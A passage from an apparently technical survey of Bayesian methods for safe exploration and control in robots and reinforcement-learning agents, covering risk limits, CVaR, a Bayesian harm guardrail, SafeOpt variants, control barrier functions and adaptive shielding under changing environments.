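| Situation | Belief | Mean | Cantelli limit | Exact limit | True slip chance | Step allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
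| Dry floor, plain updating | Beta(1, 99) | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 1% | Yes |
| Ten steps after the spill, plain updating | Beta(4, 106) | 3.6% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 30% | Yes |
| Ten wet steps after a uniform prior | Beta(4, 8) | 33% | 73% | 51% | 30% | No |
| Dry floor, forgetting factor 0.9 | Beta(1, 11) | 8.3% | 31% | 19% | 1% | No |
| First slip after the spill, hazard rate 1/100 | Mixture of Beta(2, 1) and Beta(2, 99) | 24% | Above 100% | 84% | 30% | No |

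With plain updating, the robot passes its safety test on a floor where it slips on three steps in ten. Three standard deviations add only 5.3 percentage points to the mean, because the 98 dry steps have made the standard deviation small. A fourth slip on the next step would raise the limit to 10.4% and stop the robot. The exact limit is worse here because, at 6.0%, it leaves more room for further slips before the robot stops.

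With the forgetting factor, the robot stays blocked on the dry floor even under the exact limit of 19%. Cantelli's inequality does add delay in other cases. A robot that starts from a uniform prior and keeps all its data needs 38 safe steps in a row to pass the test with Cantelli's limit, but 21 with the exact one.

In the last row, Cantelli's limit exceeds 100%, so it gives no information about the slip chance, but it still leads to the right decision. Across these five beliefs, the decision depends on how the robot handles old data, not on which of the two limits it uses.

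### Tests on a slippery bridge

Mitta and colleagues tested their method in an agent with two learners. One uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns how much reward each action leads to. The other maintains the belief and removes every action whose Cantelli limit exceeds a maximum. If no action passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest expected risk.

The required confidence falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so the limit approaches the mean in familiar places. This schedule would work poorly in a changing environment, because visits made before a spill would still lower the required confidence, and the robot would be least careful in the corridors it used most.

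The main test was a 20 × 20 grid with a narrow bridge between unsafe areas. The agent moved in its chosen direction 96% of the time and otherwise slipped in a random other direction. It could see two steps ahead and estimated risk over two steps. Of the three priors, the uniform one gave every direction the same count, the weak one gave the intended direction a count of 12 against 1 for each alternative, and the accurate one gave it 96 against 1. The results below are averages over ten runs with five possible actions.

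| Prior | Maximum risk | Episodes | Successful crossings | Entries into unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uniform | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| None (Q-learning with a penalty) | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

With the 1% maximum, the accurate prior led to almost thirty times as many failures as the weak one. The weak prior overestimated the chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe square (6.25% instead of 1%), so the agent kept away from unsafe squares, whereas the accurate prior let it walk right beside them. The prior and the maximum therefore have to be chosen together, since a pessimistic prior can compensate for a maximum that is too loose.

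The uniform prior with a 1% maximum failed in a different way. When the agent first saw an unsafe square nearby, it judged every action too risky and picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then looked safest, so the agent chose it on every later visit. In one run it picked "stay" and remained on the same square until it slipped off. The weak prior had a similar problem with nine actions instead of five. Only 17.6 of 500 episodes ended in a crossing and 14.5 in an unsafe state, while the rest ended in neither.

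In a second test, based on the game Pac-Man, the agent had to collect two pieces of food without being caught by a ghost. Training continued until 75% of all episodes had been successful. This took 311 episodes with a two-step horizon (77 of them failures) and 275 with a three-step horizon (68 failures). Q-learning never succeeded in 1,500 episodes. Each figure comes from a single run. Mitta and colleagues also note that a longer horizon may help only because it raises all the risk estimates, which has much the same effect as lowering the maximum.

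The results are evidence that the method makes early exploration safer. The transition probabilities stayed fixed in every test, so the results do not show how well the method works in a changing environment.

### From one step to a whole mission

On the bridge, the agent with the accurate prior and a 1% maximum risk failed in 14.4 of 500 episodes, or 2.9%. The failure rate could exceed 1% because the maximum applied only to the next two steps, and a crossing takes at least 22.

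If the chance of slipping on the floor is 1% at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A designer can keep the risk over the whole mission to at most 10% by limiting the risk at each step to 0.1%, even if the slips are not independent.

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, identify the same gap in controllers that act on a belief about the robot's own position. They propose a method that bounds the probability of failure over a finite horizon, whereas earlier methods guaranteed safety at each moment.

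The 63% figure assumes that the robot knows its slip chance. Under the belief Beta(1, 99), which has the same mean of 1%, the average probability of slipping during the mission is only 50%. This is because all 100 steps share the same unknown slip chance, so slips are concentrated in missions on slippery floors, and more missions finish without any. The mission risk is also very uncertain, since the robot can be 90% confident only that it is under 90%. To be 90% confident that it is under 10%, the robot would need 2,185 safe steps in a row, starting from a uniform prior, compared with 21 for the rule about single steps.

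Even that many steps would be enough only if the floor stayed the same. With a hazard rate of 1/100, there is a 63% chance that the floor changes at least once during a mission of 100 steps, and with a hazard rate of 1/1000 the chance is about 10%. An estimate for the whole mission therefore has to account for floors the robot has not encountered yet, and for those the robot can rely only on its prior.

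### Averaging over the worst cases

A limit on the probability of failure treats all failures alike, so a scratched wheel counts as much as a fall down the stairs. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also accounts for severity by averaging the results over the worst fraction α of cases.

Suppose a robot earns 10 units per delivery, except in the 5% of cases where it falls and loses 90. The average result is 5. The worst 20% of deliveries are the 5% that end in falls and another 15% that go well, so the CVaR at α = 0.2 is (0.05 × −90 + 0.15 × 10) / 0.2, or −15. A slower route that always earns 4 has a lower average but a much better CVaR of 4.

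CVaR can be defined equivalently as the worst expected result an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The adversary may multiply any probability by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. In the delivery example, the adversary raises the chance of a fall from 5% to 25%, and the expected result is again −15.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies this measure to the total return in a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The paper proves that the adversary can then divide its budget between the belief and the environment's randomness. With α = 0.2 the budget is a factor of 5, so the adversary might make a wet floor 2.5 times as probable and double the probability of a particular slip on it. A policy that does well against this adversary guards against both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

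Rigter and colleagues turn the problem into a game between the agent and an adversary. After the agent chooses an action, the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor. Its remaining budget is then divided by the factor it applied to the state that actually occurs. The agent's best guaranteed result in this game equals the best achievable CVaR. The game is too large to solve exactly, so they use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. They use a Gaussian process to select which factors the adversary should try.

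A test by Rigter and colleagues shows why an agent should use its whole belief and not only the mean. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can place six bets of up to 10 units each. Its chance of winning is unknown, but its prior has a mean of 91%. If the chance were known to be 91%, six losses in a row would happen about once in 1.8 million games. Under the full prior, the probability is 1.9%, because an agent that loses its first bets is probably playing a game with poor odds. A method that optimized the worst 3% of cases using only the mean ended with nothing in those cases. Rigter and colleagues' algorithm kept 9.98 of its 10 units in those cases because it hardly bet.

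This caution lowers the average return. Over 2,000 episodes of the betting game, an agent that maximized its expected return ended with 59.4 units on average, while the cautious one ended with 10.0. In a second test, a simulated car crossed a road network with unknown travel times. The algorithm raised the average return in the worst 3% of episodes from 5.6 to 23.5, but lowered the overall average from 50.2 to 29.6. It also needed 256 seconds of computation per episode, compared with 74 for the agent that maximized expected return.

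For each episode, Rigter and colleagues drew the true environment from the agent's prior and kept it fixed, so the prior was correct by construction. If the prior had been wrong, the adversary might not have helped much, because it can only multiply probabilities already in the belief. If the robot gives a wet floor a probability of one in a million, an adversary with α = 0.2 can raise this to at most five in a million.

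### Risk aversion that fades with data

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use CVaR only against epistemic uncertainty. In their Bayesian risk formulation, the value of a state satisfies

value(s) = max over a of CVaR over θ of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected value of the next state under θ ],

where θ is the unknown environment and follows the current belief. The agent averages over ordinary randomness as usual but assumes that θ is among the less favourable possibilities. Their α has the opposite meaning to Rigter and colleagues': it is the share of cases that the average ignores, so α = 0.8 refers to the worst 20%.

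Wang and Zhou prove that this value is, on average, lower than the policy's true value, and that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the difference to a tenth. The difference also depends on α. For a Gaussian belief, the average of the worst 20% is 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.7 for the worst 1%.

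The method was tested on Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which the player slides on ice and can get stuck in holes. The player did not know the chance of escaping from a hole. When that chance was 10% per attempt, the most cautious setting (α = 0.99) gave the lowest regret. When it was 60% or 80%, α = 0.8 did best, since falling into a hole did little harm and let the player learn how easy it was to get out. The most cautious setting took 253 seconds to run, compared with 34 for α = 0.9, whose regret was nearly as low even when escape was hardest. The test measured regret and did not limit how often the player fell in.

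The theorem assumes that all the observations come from one fixed environment. In a changing environment, pessimism that fades with the number of observations has the same weakness as Cantelli's limit, because stale data reduce it as much as fresh data do. The average slip chance in the worst tenth of the belief Beta(4, 106) is only 7.3%, so a CVaR rule with a 10% limit would also let the robot walk on the wet floor.

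### The worst theory that is still plausible

An agent can look for the most pessimistic explanation that is still plausible given its data, instead of averaging over bad cases. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop this idea as a possible guardrail for AI systems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the belief to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the correct expert is in the minority. Following the most worried expert is safe but may rule out every action, so they first exclude experts whose theories have become too improbable.

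A theory here is a complete probabilistic description of how the observations arise. The procedure has three steps:

1. Rank the theories from most to least probable given the data.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. For a proposed action, take the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.

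Here α is a cut-off for plausibility and is unrelated to CVaR. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm. The proof relies on a property of Bayes' rule that limits the effect of unlucky observations. They can lower the probability of the true theory, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ.

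The earlier robot starts out 95% sure that its floor is dry (a 1% slip chance) rather than wet (30%). Its expected risk is 2.5%, so a rule based on expected risk would let it walk at once. If the designer wants 90% certainty that the robot will not underestimate the risk on a wet floor, δ is 0.1 and α must be below 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. At first the wet theory stays in the set and the harm estimate is 30%, which blocks the robot. After seven safe steps under supervision, the wet theory drops out and the estimate falls to 1%. On a wet floor, the probability that the first seven steps are all safe is 0.7⁷, or 8%, which is within the allowed 10%.

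Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. After enough data, this theory's harm estimate is at least as high as the true one, but the result does not give the amount needed.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten actions had ten binary features. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determined which features contributed to the reward, so there were 1,024 theories, all equally probable at the start. The agent sought high rewards, but if a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps, and each setting ran for 10,000 episodes.

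The results depended strongly on α. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used plain expected risk, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. For actions whose true chance of explosion was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when α was large.

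These intermediate settings also lack a useful guarantee. With 1,024 equally probable theories, 90% certainty that the estimate is at or above the true risk requires α below about 0.0001, and at values that low the guardrail blocks almost everything. For larger α, the estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but much of that success came from less dangerous actions.

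Even a perfect estimate of each action's risk does not make an episode safe if the limit per action is too high. Bengio and colleagues included a guardrail that was given the true theory, and it still allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. If every action carried exactly that risk, an episode of 25 actions would end in an explosion 93% of the time.

They list several open problems, including the amount of computation the probabilities require, the effect of errors in them, and how to limit excessive caution. Another problem concerns the record of harm. While a slip sensor works, the theories "the robot slips" and "the sensor records a slip" predict the same data, so the data cannot separate them. If the sensor then fails, the data favour the theory about the record. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set until the sensor fails.

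### When no theory includes the change

The guarantee holds only if the true theory has a prior probability above zero. On the dusty floor described earlier, the robot became almost certain of a wrong theory, so this procedure would have estimated the risk of harm at 1% when the true chance of slipping was 8%.

A change in the environment causes the same problem. Bengio and colleagues' main bound allows observations that depend on one another, but in the bandit test the hidden vector stayed fixed throughout each episode. Suppose the robot's two theories are "always dry" and "always wet", and the floor gets wet after 98 safe steps. Neither theory describes this change, and by then the wet theory is so improbable that it takes about 40 more steps, including a dozen slips, to return to the set.

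A theory may describe a whole sequence of observations, so the designer can add theories that include the change. One way is to add a separate theory for each step at which the floor could get wet, with prior probabilities that match a hazard rate of 1/100. After any run of safe steps, the most probable of these theories is that the floor gets wet on the next step. That theory predicts a 30% chance of slipping, and no choice of α removes it, so the robot never moves.

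Another way is to use a single theory in which the floor has a 1% chance of getting wet at each step. This theory gives every sequence of observations the same probability as the list does, but after a long safe run its slip chance for the next step is only about 2%. The guarantee holds for both versions, but for the list it covers the slip chance on the floor as it actually is at that moment, while for the single theory it covers the chance given what the robot could know. With the single theory, the robot may therefore step onto a floor that has just become wet.

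## Blocking unsafe actions with safe sets and shields

The floor robot's rule only accepts or rejects the next step, but most agents have more options. A robot may have to pick a safe speed out of a hundred, or find a motor command that keeps it away from a stairwell. It can do this with a safe set, which contains the states, actions or settings that it can certify as safe under its current belief. It can also pass each proposed action through a shield, or safety filter, which replaces the action if the risk is too high. Both depend on the belief, so the agent has to recompute them as the belief changes.

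### Growing a safe set from a known point

Suppose a robot starts to brake 0.75 metres before an obstacle, and its designer wants to find the highest speed at which it still stops in time. The safety margin is the distance left when the robot stops, and a negative margin means a collision. The robot can measure the margin at a given speed only by trying that speed.

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, handles such problems with a Gaussian process. For every speed x, the Gaussian process gives a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the margin. The designer supplies a seed, which is a speed already known to be safe, and a limit L on how much the margin can change per unit of speed. SafeOpt certifies a new speed x′ if some speed x in the safe set satisfies

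l(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ 0.

Suppose the seed is 0.5 metres per second, its lower bound is 0.6 metres, and L is 1. SafeOpt then certifies every speed up to 1.1. The robot tests 1.1 and gets a lower bound of 0.4, which certifies speeds up to 1.5. Testing 1.5 gives a lower bound of 0.1, which extends the certified speeds to 1.6. The gains shrink as the robot approaches the true limit, which is 1.73 on a dry floor where it brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

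SafeOpt considers only the certified settings that might be the best or whose results could enlarge the safe set, and it tests the one with the widest error bar. It can certify a new setting only from a certified one nearby, so it cannot cross an unsafe gap to reach a safe region on the other side. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) uses a variant that drops the Lipschitz constant L and certifies any setting whose lower bound is above the safety threshold.

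All of this assumes that the margin at each speed stays the same. If the floor gets wet and the robot brakes at only 0.8 metres per second squared, it needs 1.4 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. SafeOpt still counts that speed as safe because of the tests on the dry floor.

### Safe sets that expire

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) extends SafeOpt to margins that change over time. In its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, every certificate weakens with age unless new data renew it, and there is no change detector.

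It does this in two ways. One is a kernel that includes time, as described earlier. The other is a limit D, supplied by the designer, on how much the margin at any setting can change in one time step. At each step, the algorithm widens its previous bounds by D in both directions and keeps only the part that overlaps with the Gaussian process's current bounds. It then certifies x′ if some x in the previous safe set satisfies

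l(x) − L × |x − x′| − D ≥ 0.

In the braking example, if D is 0.05 metres, the seed's lower bound of 0.6 falls by 0.05 at every step, as long as the robot makes no further tests and the Gaussian process doesn't give a higher one. After one step, the bound supports speeds up to 1.0 instead of 1.1. After twelve steps, the seed fails its own test and drops out of the safe set.

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the safe set is safe at every time step. The proof requires correct values of L and D, a suitable kernel, and a correct limit on the complexity of the functions. Their guarantee of finding a nearly optimal setting is weaker because it applies only after the problem stops changing.

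A synthetic test shows why an algorithm must be able to remove even the seed from its safe set. The safe region was a circle of radius 1 that moved back and forth every 50 steps. The seed was 0.3 from the centre at the start, but at step 30 it was about 1.09 away and therefore unsafe. SafeOpt still treated it as safe, while TVSafeOpt removed it. TVSafeOpt also had 77.3% less cumulative regret.

The second test simulated a station with three gas compressors that wore down while the demand for gas varied. The algorithm had to minimize power use within the compressors' operating limits. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, and 97.6% fewer than those of a method that approximated the limits with straight lines. But TVSafeOpt's sets also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region than SafeOpt's, and its cumulative regret was 74.9% higher. Its safe sets still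 contained some unsafe settings, so they fell short of the theorem's guarantee.

One explanation may be that the theorem applies to a different version of the algorithm. Li and colleagues note that limits such as L and D are hard to estimate. In their experimental details, they describe a practical version that needs neither and certifies any setting whose lower bound is at least zero. If the compressor test used this version, as seems likely, its results do not test the theorem.

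### Detecting a change and starting again

Holzapfel and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their algorithm, Event-Triggered SafeOpt, runs ordinary SafeOpt as though nothing will change and watches for evidence that something has. After each trial it compares the measured performance with the prediction, and declares a change if

|measured − predicted| > a × standard deviation + b,

where b allows for measurement noise and a sets how large a surprise the algorithm tolerates. It then switches to a backup controller, measures how well that performs, and restarts SafeOpt from there. Of the old data, it keeps only the surprising measurement. This is a simpler test than the changepoint inference described earlier, because it gives a yes or no instead of a probability.

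The threshold depends on the model's uncertainty. During exploration, SafeOpt picks settings with wide error bars, so only a result very far from the prediction counts as a change. After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm stops exploring and uses the setting it predicts to be best, and it can then detect smaller changes. In theory, a and b should grow slowly with time to limit false alarms. Holzapfel and colleagues used smaller values of a and b because the theoretical thresholds could miss changes in later rounds.

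The experimenters tested the algorithm on a small quadcopter, where it tuned four settings of the controller that keeps the aircraft on its path. The manufacturer's default settings served as the backup. Partway through, the experimenters changed either the flight path or the strength of another controller, which stabilizes the aircraft's tilt. They compared the algorithm with two versions of SafeOpt, one that explored throughout and one that stopped exploring after a fixed number of rounds.

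| Test | SafeOpt, always exploring | SafeOpt, limited exploration | Event-Triggered SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, tilt controller at 65% strength | 50 crashes in 50 runs | No crashes | No crashes |
| Real quadcopter, tilt controller at 40% strength | 2 crashes in 10 runs | 2 crashes in 10 runs | No crashes in 10 runs |

The simulation is strong evidence that continuing to explore on stale data is dangerous. The hardware result is much weaker evidence, because even if the new algorithm's true crash rate were 20%, it would complete ten runs without a crash about 11% of the time. In a milder test, where the path changed from a figure eight to an hourglass, the trigger did not fire, so the algorithm avoided a needless restart.

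### Bounded change or reliable detection

TVSafeOpt assumes a limit on every change in the environment. Event-Triggered SafeOpt does not, but it assumes that the environment stays fixed for some minimum time between changes and that the algorithm detects every change that matters. It also assumes a backup that is safe under all conditions, and settings that do not cause a failure in the first trial after a change. This last assumption covers the most dangerous moment, before the algorithm can detect the change.

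At 1.5 metres per second, the wet floor cuts the robot's margin from 0.19 metres to −0.66 metres. To allow for this drop, the limit D would have to be at least 0.84 metres. D applies to every speed, and no margin can exceed 0.75 metres, so with a D that large TVSafeOpt could not certify any speed, including zero. With a smaller D, its certificates would be wrong after the spill.

Event-Triggered SafeOpt would also fail at 1.5 metres per second, because the robot would hit the obstacle in the same trial that revealed the change. At 1.0 metres per second, the margin would drop from 0.5 metres to about 0.13, so the robot would stop in time, detect the change, and return to its slow speed. Detection therefore comes soon enough only if the robot had enough margin before the spill.

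TVSafeOpt's assumption fits slow wear better. Event-Triggered SafeOpt may miss small changes for many rounds, and Li and colleagues criticize such triggers because they may not fire reliably.

### Control barrier functions

SafeOpt chooses settings between trials. A control barrier function works during a trial and limits each motor command. It is a function h of the physical state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, f is the motion that happens without one, and g describes the command's effect. The safety condition is

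∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes under command u. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = 0.5h. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly close to it, and not at all at the edge. A system that starts in the set and always meets this condition stays in the set.

For a robot near a stairwell, let h be its distance from the top step in metres. With α(h) = 0.5h, its speed towards the stairs in metres per second can be at most half of h, so the limit is 1 metre per second at 2 metres and 0.2 at 0.4 metres. If the policy's command exceeds this limit, the filter applies the closest command that meets the condition.

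Suppose the floor also slopes towards the stairs, so the robot slides at an unknown speed w. Leung and Paré (2025) give a general Bayesian method for this kind of uncertainty in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*. It uses a credible set, a set of models with a total probability of at least 1 − η under the belief. The command must satisfy the condition for every model in the set.

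If the robot estimates a 95% probability that w is between 0 and 0.15 metres per second, it has to plan for 0.15. Its speed towards the stairs may then be at most 0.5h − 0.15. This limit is 0.85 metres per second at 2 metres from the stairs and zero at 0.3 metres. If it is any closer, the robot must back away. If it can reverse at only 0.1 metres per second, no command satisfies the limit within 0.1 metres of the stairs.

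Uncertainty about g can be worse. In the simulated runner described earlier, a change of mode reversed the effect of some motors. If the credible set contains models with both signs, a command that moves the robot away from the stairs in one model moves it towards them in another. Near the edge, there may be no command that is safe in both models.

### One guarantee for all time

Leung and Paré's guarantee does not weaken over a long mission, unlike the per-step risk limits in the previous section. If the true model is in the credible set, the filter keeps the robot safe for all time. The set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − η, so the robot stays safe for all time with at least that probability. No new randomness enters at each step, because the only uncertainty is about which fixed, deterministic model is true.

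This argument depends on the model staying fixed. With a hazard rate of 1/100, a 95% credible set can leave out a new spill entirely, while a 99.5% set has to include some models of newly changed floors. If the prior over those floors is broad, the robot would need commands that are safe on almost any surface, and such commands may not exist.

Leung and Paré apply their method to physical systems whose structure the designer knows but whose stored energy the agent has to learn. The energy can affect both the edge of the safe set and the system's motion, so they use a separate credible set for each. If each credible set is allowed a 5% chance of failure, the overall guarantee is at least 90%.

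The filter was tested on a simulated mass on a spring, with a Gaussian process trained on 25 noisy observations. The original controller broke limits on position and energy, and the filter prevented these violations. In repeated trials with 20 observations, violations became more common as the failure budgets grew. More data made them rarer. The observed violation rates were closer to the predicted bounds for large budgets than for the small ones a cautious designer would choose. The spring's properties stayed the same in every trial.

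### Shielding with inferred dynamics

A robot with many sensors and joints may have no hand-written model to put into such a condition. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, learn the model in advance and adjust it during operation. They use a function encoder, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

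predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

The functions g₁ to g_k are neural networks trained on 1,000 simulated episodes with different values of gravity, friction, mass and other properties. They stay fixed after training. In a new environment, the agent fits only the weights b₁ to b_k, using least squares on the transitions it has observed. This takes little computation. The policy receives the weights as a description of the current environment.

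Like the hidden-parameter models described earlier, the function encoder uses a weighted sum, but it gives a single best estimate of the weights rather than a probability distribution over them. The shield therefore needs error bars from another source.

At each step, the shield first checks whether the agent is so far from danger that no single action could cause harm. If so, the policy acts freely. Otherwise the shield does the following:

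1. Sample several candidate actions from the policy.
2. Predict the next state for each.
3. Compute each candidate's predicted safety margin and subtract an allowance for prediction error.
4. Choose at random among the highest-scoring candidates with a positive score.

For obstacle avoidance, the allowance is twice the error bound Γ, because the predicted positions of the agent and the obstacle could each be wrong by up to Γ. Suppose the agent must stay 20 cm from an obstacle and Γ is 4 cm. An action with a predicted distance of 30 cm scores 30 − 20 − 8 = 2 and passes, while one with a predicted distance of 27 cm scores −1 and fails.

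### Where the error bound comes from

The bound Γ comes from conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors and does not trust the model's own account of its uncertainty. The basic version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some data that the model was not trained on and records its errors there. To get a bound that fails with probability at most δ, it sorts the n errors and takes the one at position

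⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose the errors in nine test stops were 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 8 cm. For δ = 10%, the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the bound is the ninth error, 8 cm. If the next stop comes from the same conditions as the first nine, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the ten. It can exceed 8 cm only by being the largest, so the chance of that is at most 10%. The method doesn't require any assumption about how the errors are distributed. For the 2% failure rate that Kwon and colleagues chose, it needs at least 49 past errors.

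The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the errors carries no information. A spill breaks this condition, because nine good stops on a dry floor provide no bound for the tenth on a wet one. The condition can fail even in a fixed environment, because an agent moves through different situations over time. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which adjusts the bound as new errors occur.

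The agent also needs time to collect errors, so the shield works without the conformal allowance during the first 100 steps of every episode. The hidden properties change at the start of each episode, so the allowance is missing when the agent has the least information about its environment.

### What the shield achieved

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run share of unsafe steps. Let δ be the failure rate of the conformal bound and ε the share of steps at which no action passes the test. If an action passes, it fails with probability at most δ. If none passes, the proof assumes the worst and counts the step as unsafe. This gives

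share of unsafe steps ≤ (1 − ε)δ + ε = δ + ε(1 − δ).

With δ = 2% and ε = 0, the bound is 2%, or at most 20 unsafe steps per 1,000 on average. With ε = 5%, it is 6.9%. Nobody knows ε in advance, so the theorem does not guarantee any particular level of safety. It also assumes the conformal bound's 2% failure rate, which the adaptive method only aims for.

The experiments used two simulated robots on four tasks, such as reaching a goal among obstacles. Each method had three training runs. The full system combined the shield with a training penalty for actions with a high expected cost. In Kwon and colleagues' plots, it had one of the better combinations of reward and safety, including in tests with extra obstacles and physical properties outside the training range. The six competing algorithms had an advantage because they received the true physical properties, which the new system had to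 infer. The shield increased the computing time of an episode by 5% to 45%.

The detailed tables are less clear. Without any shield, the standard algorithm RCPO already had fewer than 2% unsafe steps on five of the eight combinations of robot and task. The full system's results depended on how many candidate actions the shield sampled, with no consistent pattern:

| Candidate actions per step | Combinations (out of 8) with fewer unsafe steps than RCPO |
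|---|---|
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 7 |

Kwon and colleagues attribute this to random sampling and large prediction errors. Three training runs are too few to separate a real effect from chance. The largest improvement came with a different base algorithm, PPO-Lag, on a task where a robot follows a circle. The shield and the new training method together cut unsafe steps from 13.4% to 2.4%. But the training method alone cut them to 2.2%, so the shield probably contributed little there.

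### Doubting the model of other people

A walking person is harder to predict than a floor, and no list of hidden parameters covers everything the person might do. Fisac and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let the robot keep a belief about how far to trust its own model. The model assigns each possible movement a a value Q(a), for example according to how much closer it brings the person to a likely destination. The predicted probability of each movement is

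P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a)).

The number β measures confidence in the model. The person almost always makes the movement with the highest value if β is large, and every movement is equally likely if β is zero. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about β after each movement it observes.

Suppose a person can step in four directions, with a value of 1 for a step towards the door and 0 for the others. With β = 4, the model gives 95% probability to the step towards the door and 1.7% to each of the others. With β = 0, each direction has 25%. The robot initially assigns 90% probability to β = 4 and 10% to β = 0. Then the person steps to the left, perhaps to avoid a puddle that the robot hasn't detected. The probability that β is 0 rises to 62%, and the predicted chance of another step to the left rises from 4% to 16%. A second step to the left raises the probability that β is 0 to 96%.

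The robot has learned that its model is currently unreliable, without learning about the puddle, so it spreads its predictions over more of the room and keeps a greater distance. In this example, about two steps towards the door cancel the evidence from one unexpected step. After a long spell of predictable walking, however, the robot reacts more slowly to a surprise, as it did on the floor. A hazard rate on β would limit this slowdown.

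Low confidence makes the predictions cautious only if the movements the model allows include what the person actually does. If the person starts to run and the model allows only walking steps, even β = 0 gives predictions that are too narrow.

### When nothing passes the test

Every method in this section can reach a point where it has no certified option, and each responds differently. TVSafeOpt stops when its safe set is empty and can't restart, because each new certificate depends on the previous safe set. Stopping is acceptable for an experiment, but a compressor station still has to run at some setting to meet demand. Event-Triggered SafeOpt falls back on a backup controller, which is assumed to be safe. Leung and Paré's theorem assumes that a safe command always exists, and they give no fallback for when none does.

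Adaptive Shielding takes the candidate action with the highest score, even if that score is negative. The candidates all come from the policy, so they may not include an emergency stop if the policy rarely proposes one. A designer could fix this by adding a backup action to the candidates at every step. Confidence-based prediction has a corresponding problem when the person's possible positions spread across the whole room and every path looks too risky. Stopping then helps only if the person walks around the robot.

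The safe set can also shrink until it no longer contains the agent's current state. An agent that tunes settings can switch to a safer one before the next trial, but a robot cannot instantly move to a safer place. Suppose the floor robot is halfway along a corridor when it slips for the first time. If its hazard rate is 1/100, its rule now forbids moving forward or back, since it would cross the same floor either way. It can stand still if the corridor is level, but on a ramp it might slide, and a quadcopter in the same position has to keep flying.

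A barrier function can help a robot return to the safe set if a suitable command exists. Outside the set, h is negative, so the condition requires h to rise. With α(h) = 0.5h and h = −0.2 metres, the robot must move back towards the set at 0.1 metres per second or faster. However, Leung and Paré's guarantee covers only robots that start inside the set.

A more reliable approach is to make sure that the backup will work before it is needed. The robot would allow an action only if the backup would still be safe afterwards in the worst environment the designer considers possible. In the braking example, the backup is to stop. With 0.75 metres to spare, the robot can stop from 1.73 metres per second on a dry floor but only from 1.1 on a wet one. If it never exceeds 1.1, it can stop in time even on a floor that has just got wet, without having to detect the spill first. However, when the floor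 is dry, it moves more than a third slower than it safely could. If the designer also has to allow for ice, where the robot brakes at only 0.3 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 0.67.

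## Planning for safety while expecting to learn

The filters described so far check an action against the robot's current belief and ignore what the robot could learn later. Suppose the floor robot has to cross a strip that has a 20% chance of being icy, and it will fall if there is ice. Crossing has an 80% chance of being safe, so a rule that requires 95% blocks the trip.

The robot also carries a probe that it can use from the edge of the strip, and the probe is right 90% of the time on either surface. If the robot tests first and crosses only on a "dry" result, it falls only when the strip is icy and the probe misses the ice. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, so the whole plan is safe with probability 98%. A 95% safety rule that accounts for the later test therefore allows the robot to approach the strip.

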